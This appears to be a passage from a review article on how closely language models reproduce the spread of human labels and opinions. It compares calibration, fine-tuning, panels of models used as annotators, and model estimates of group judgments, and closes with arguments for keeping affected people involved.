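A third study is consistent with this interpretation. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave two models one positive and one negative example, chosen at random, for each of three labelling tasks. The models got better at choosing the majority label, but their average distance from the split in human labels increased.

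### Training on human distributions

The remedy that takes the least work is to correct the model's percentages afterwards, without changing the model. For example, a model might give 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% for four options when people actually split 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression to many such pairs of model and human shares, used it to adjust the model's shares on new survey questions, and rescaled them to add up to 100%. This improved the match with human answers in 94.8% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale.

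Most of that gain came from distributions built from repeated single answers, which were poor to begin with. For five leading models, stated percentages improved by only about 5 points. One to ten example questions were often enough, which suggests that the regression mainly learns how much to moderate extreme percentages. That is useful, but it can't show which questions divide people if the model's own percentages don't. The effect also varied by region, with the average match rising from 70 to 81 for Central Africa and falling from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand.

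Retraining the model can help more. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), retraining raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among people, and made the models better at ranking questions by how much people disagreed. But the simulated distributions still differed significantly from the human ones on nearly all 22 questions.

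Lu and colleagues tried retraining on labels. They trained models to give a label, a short rationale that mentions why people might disagree, and a confidence score that should equal the share of annotators who chose that label. A second stage of training rewarded the model for good rationales and for confidence close to the human share. These are the average distances for Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters:

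| Training | Sarcasm | Emotion | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Majority labels only | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Labels, rationales and confidence | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Full two-stage method | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

Teaching the model to express uncertainty brought most of the improvement beyond ordinary training, and the elaborate second stage added little. The full method did not reduce accuracy on the majority label.

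The improvement carried over much less to other tasks. After training on emotion, the distance between the model's shares and the human ones on sarcasm fell from 0.423 to 0.301, but their correlation rose only from 0.34 to 0.36. After training on sarcasm, the distance on offensiveness fell, but the correlation got slightly worse. The model seems to have learned to be less extreme in general, but little about what divides people on a new task. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning reduced the distance by 14 points on the training questions but only 7 on new ones.

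Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues' paper of the same name, tries to get round this by training a base model on many different tasks at once. The researchers took data from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, subjective labels and random draws from known distributions. The model reads a description of a task and then predicts a series of answers to it, often all from the same person. Because the answers vary and none counts as correct, the model does best by learning how likely each answer is.

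On datasets from sources not used in training, the method beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones, all measured from token probabilities. The trained models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests with a single right answer, and Sorensen and colleagues think developers may need separate models for the two kinds of task.

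## Studies that use model outputs as a panel of annotators

Researchers can also use models as a panel of annotators, collecting many labels for each item and counting how often each one appears. The labels might come from repeated runs of one model, from different models, or from one model prompted with different personas. Such a panel is useful only if its labels differ on the items that divide people, and in similar proportions.

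### Runs, sizes and mixtures

In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of building a panel. They varied the generation settings of a single model, combined models of different sizes from one family, and pooled unrelated models. They counted each output as one participant and gave the models exactly the instructions that human annotators had received.

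Their task was natural language inference, where annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). People often disagree about the answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "yeah i can believe that" followed by "I agree with what you said." Two of four annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral.

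Panels of several models could produce label distributions similar to the human ones, but the models also made idiosyncratic judgments and disagreed in different patterns than people did. The total label counts over two sentence pairs can match, for example, even if people are unanimous on the first pair and evenly split on the second while the models do the reverse. The models' explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can help generate diverse annotations but should not simply replace annotators where authentic human diversity matters.

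Repeated runs of one model seem to make the least varied panel. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the actions that models recommended in short scenarios with the ones that people preferred. Where people split about evenly, runs of the same model agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and different models agreed more than 83% of the time. The models were recommending an action rather than answering as a randomly chosen person would, so a different prompt might have produced more variety.

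*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports the most favourable result for mixed panels. The total variation distance between the panel's labels and the human labels was 0.49, not much more than the 0.45 between two random groups of the human annotators. For single models it was 0.57 to 0.59. Some improvement was guaranteed, because each single model put 100% on one label, and an average of several distributions can never be further from the human one than its members are on average. The 0.45 was probably also easy to approach, since a distance that large between two human groups suggests each group was very small.

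### How many people a panel is worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses a more intuitive measure of a panel, its human-equivalent size. This is the number of randomly chosen people who would come as close to the full distribution of human labels as the panel does.

They measure closeness by squared error: take the difference between the panel's share and the human share for each label, square it, and add up the squares. Suppose again that 60% of people call a comment hateful. One person who answers "hateful" represents a distribution of 100% and 0%, with an error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. One who answers "not hateful" has an error of (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72. The expected error of a randomly chosen person is therefore

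0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48

One random person's answer for this comment has an expected error of 0.48. Averaging the answers of *m* random people divides that error by *m*, so two people have an expected error of 0.24 and ten have 0.048. A panel's human-equivalent size is one person's expected error divided by the panel's error. If every model answers "hateful", the panel's error is 0.32 and its size is 0.48 ÷ 0.32 = 1.5 people, however many models it has. If every model answers "not hateful", its size is two-thirds of a person.

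A panel that always gives the majority label does better on items that people disagree about less. On a comment that human annotators split 80/20 on, such a panel is equivalent to four annotators. A human-equivalent size of three or four therefore doesn't show that a panel splits the way people do, because a panel could reach that size by always picking the majority label on fairly lopsided items.

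Li and colleagues tested 32 models from ten developers, including fairly recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model gave one label per item at a temperature of 0. The main tests covered three language inference tasks, each with 1,000 items and 100 human labels per item. Two tasks used the three labels described above, and the third involved choosing which of two hypotheses better explained what happened between two events. Li and colleagues also estimated what would happen if they kept adding similar models.

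| Task | 32 models | 64 models (projected) | Unlimited models (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI dataset | 2.30 people | 2.35 | 2.39 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI dataset | 3.75 people | 3.87 | 3.99 |
| Choosing the better explanation | 3.44 people | 3.55 | 3.66 |

More models barely help because they tend to make the same errors. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions and leaves the shared ones in place. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had already shown this for accuracy. On 1,000 items, all nine of its models were wrong together 51 times, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth

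9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The result fits with Nakamura and colleagues' 13 models, which behaved more like one extra annotator than a varied group.

A simple correction for overused labels wouldn't fix the problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, a constant bias towards some labels accounted for at most 11% of the panel's squared error, and the rest varied from item to item. Changing the order of the answer options changed some labels but didn't make the models' opinions independent. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the new labels were still more closely associated with the other models' errors than if they had been changed randomly in the same way.

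Choosing the models carefully helps more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less. This raised the human-equivalent size by 11% to 33% and slightly improved the panel's accuracy. On MNLI, the best five-model panel was equivalent to about 2.5 people, more than all 32 models together. However, they chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

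Language inference differs considerably from judging hatefulness, but Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 online comments, 200 from each of five toxicity bands, with a median of 67 human votes per comment. A different set of 32 models was worth only 1.49 people. That is poor even for a panel that gives no information about disagreement. If the share of people calling a comment toxic were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, always giving the majority label would be worth two people, and so would always guessing 50%. The models probably fell short because they often missed the majority label. The five most accurate models, voting together, matched it on only about 69% of comments.

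### One estimate against several people

The strongest case for models does not involve a panel of them. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models for perspective-taking, which means estimating how a group would judge an item. The target was the share of women, men or non-binary people who would call a comment toxic. A person asked the same question has to estimate it too, so Amin and colleagues treat people and models as competing estimators. They split the expected squared error of *k* averaged estimates into three parts:

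error = bias² + (correlation × variance) + (1 − correlation) × variance ÷ *k*

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average, variance is how much they scatter around that average, and correlation is how much they err together. Increasing *k*, the number of estimates averaged, reduces only the part of the variance that the estimates don't share. Labels from a group's members are unbiased for that group, but each one is either yes or no, so a few of them give a noisy estimate. A model's estimate may be biased, but it changes little from run to run.

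Amin and colleagues tested model estimates of how different gender groups judge toxicity, using 120 comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had judged each comment, and separate annotators had estimated the groups' answers. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels, and more accurate than one person's estimate. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would find a comment toxic, and women were especially inaccurate when estimating men's judgments.

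Matching three to five people is a modest standard, however. On the 60/40 comment, the share of "hateful" labels among *k* random people has an expected squared error of 0.24 ÷ *k*. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 28 percentage points for three people and 22 for five. A model could therefore match three people with an estimate of 88%, or five with an estimate of 38%, which would wrongly imply that most people wouldn't label the comment hateful. A fixed guess of 50% is off by only 10 points here, which is as accurate as asking 24 people.

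For a yes-or-no label, this is the scale Li and colleagues use. On toxicity, one model stating a percentage was equivalent to three to five people, while 32 models voting were equivalent to about 1.5. This difference is in the same direction as the gap between stating and sampling in the survey tests, but it is not a controlled comparison, because the comments, the models and the people they were meant to match all differed.

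Combining estimates from repeated runs of one model brought small gains, as did raising the temperature. Combining similarly sized models from different families reduced the error slightly more consistently, but the result was often still worse than the best single model.

### Narrow groups and rubrics

The advantage shrinks for groups that are narrower or rarer. Amin and colleagues asked 16 models how different groups would rate the safety of chatbot conversations. All of them did worse as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors also tended to be larger for less common racial groups. But when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with at most a high school education, several models improved. Amin and colleagues suggest these men may be well represented in training data.

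Imprecise human data could explain part of the pattern. The dataset has only a little over 100 annotators, so the "true" share for a narrow group is estimated from few people. That would raise the measured error even for a perfect estimator, although it would not explain the Generation Z result.

A model can also have a low error even if it predicts differences between groups poorly. If men and non-binary people judge most comments alike, an estimate that ignores the difference will usually be close for both. Amin and colleagues therefore checked whether models could predict which comments the two groups judged differently. For men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.31 when people estimated their own group's judgments, and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the reasoning models. For women and men, the best model reached 0.34 and people 0.27,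 but with so few comments this gap could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.34 is still weak, accounting for only about 12% of the variation in the differences between groups.

Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. Amin and colleagues read models' written reasoning and found what they call criterion drift, where the model stops estimating how people would answer and instead applies the definition of toxicity to the comment. For a comment that included the phrase "men are trash", Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but the actual figure was 89%.

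The drift lowered estimates. The true average was 63%, so this helped Qwen3 8B, whose average estimate without reasoning was 79%, but hurt Qwen3 32B, whose average was already slightly low at 61%. Ni and colleagues saw something similar in DeepSeek-R1's answers.

### From a group's share to a person's label

For a yes-or-no question, the variance depends only on the share of annotators who answer yes, so a good estimate of that share also gives a good estimate of the spread. This does not hold for longer scales, where an average rating of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Even for a yes-or-no question, the share doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

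Researchers can try to fill this gap by assigning demographic personas to the members of a panel. But this risks the stereotypes seen in the survey tests, and demographics are only weakly linked to individual labels. In their 2025 paper, Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 148,000 labels from 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. As the first section described, giving the model an identifying number for each annotator helped far more than giving it demographic attributes. Adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference.

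Telling the model which annotator it was predicting also improved the predicted distributions. Orlikowski and colleagues divided the texts into a more contested and a less contested half. On the more contested half, the model given annotators' identifying numbers came closest to the actual spread of ratings. It did almost as well on that half as on the other for every task except offensiveness. Among these studies, this model comes closest to a panel that reproduces who disagrees with whom, but each simulated member is based on a particular person who has already labelled many texts.

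A model can also learn a person's labeling habits from examples in the prompt. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition with two tasks, predicting the label distribution and predicting each annotator's labels. Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the overall winner of both in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. Their model started with Spectrum Tuning and was then trained further on each dataset. To predict a person's next label, it received as many of that person's past labels as would fit in the prompt, about 16 on average for irony and 29 for sarcasm. They then removed parts of the system to test how much each one mattered.

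| System | Irony: labels wrong | Sarcasm: average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 28.9% | 15.6% |
| Without demographics | 29.5% | 15.6% |
| With one past label instead of many | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| Always the most frequent label | 31.6% | 23.9% |

Past labels mattered more than demographics on both tasks. But on irony, the winning system's error rate was only 2.7 percentage points lower than that of always giving the most frequent label, so the system could not account for most of why one person sees irony where another does not.

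For the other task, Sorensen and Choi built the distribution mainly by averaging their predictions for the people who had labelled each item. On irony, the total variation distance was 0.21, compared with 0.26 for a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also got competitive distributions by first predicting individual annotators' labels. Both methods need past labels from each annotator, so they can extend a human panel to new texts but cannot remove the need to recruit one.

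### Whether affected people should take part anyway

Some researchers have objections to simulated annotators that would remain even if the estimates improved. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews proposals to replace human participants with AI in research and product development. The proposals mostly aimed to cut costs or make data more diverse. The paper argues that substitution conflicts with the values behind involving people, namely representation, inclusion and understanding.

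Part of this objection concerns accuracy. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and found that the models could misrepresent groups and flatten the differences within them. A better model might do this less. The other part concerns power, because a human participant can object to the definition of toxicity, point out a meaning the researchers missed, or refuse to help. People can't do any of this when a model estimates their labels, even if the estimates are exactly right.

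Ordinary annotation work often gives annotators little say either. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that participation should give people a say in how developers train, align and evaluate models. It warns of "participation-washing", where a project appears inclusive because it uses a community's cheap or free labelling work but gives that community no real influence over the system. A crowd worker who picks from fixed labels for a few dollars supplies data but has hardly any such influence. The argument therefore counts most against using models to replace people who would have had some influence, and much less against using them for routine labelling.

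Amin and colleagues accept that some decisions need the direct involvement of affected people, regardless of which method is statistically better. They propose that models estimate the averages for broad groups while people concentrate on cases that need context, lived experience or legitimacy. They also want people to check the models regularly, because a model that repeats the same biased estimate could spread a single mistaken picture of a group.

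This answer is reasonable where the aim is only to measure opinion, but it is harder to apply to small groups because checking a model's estimates requires labels from members of the group. Amin and colleagues had trouble recruiting non-binary participants, and collected less than a third as many direct labels per comment from them as from women or men.
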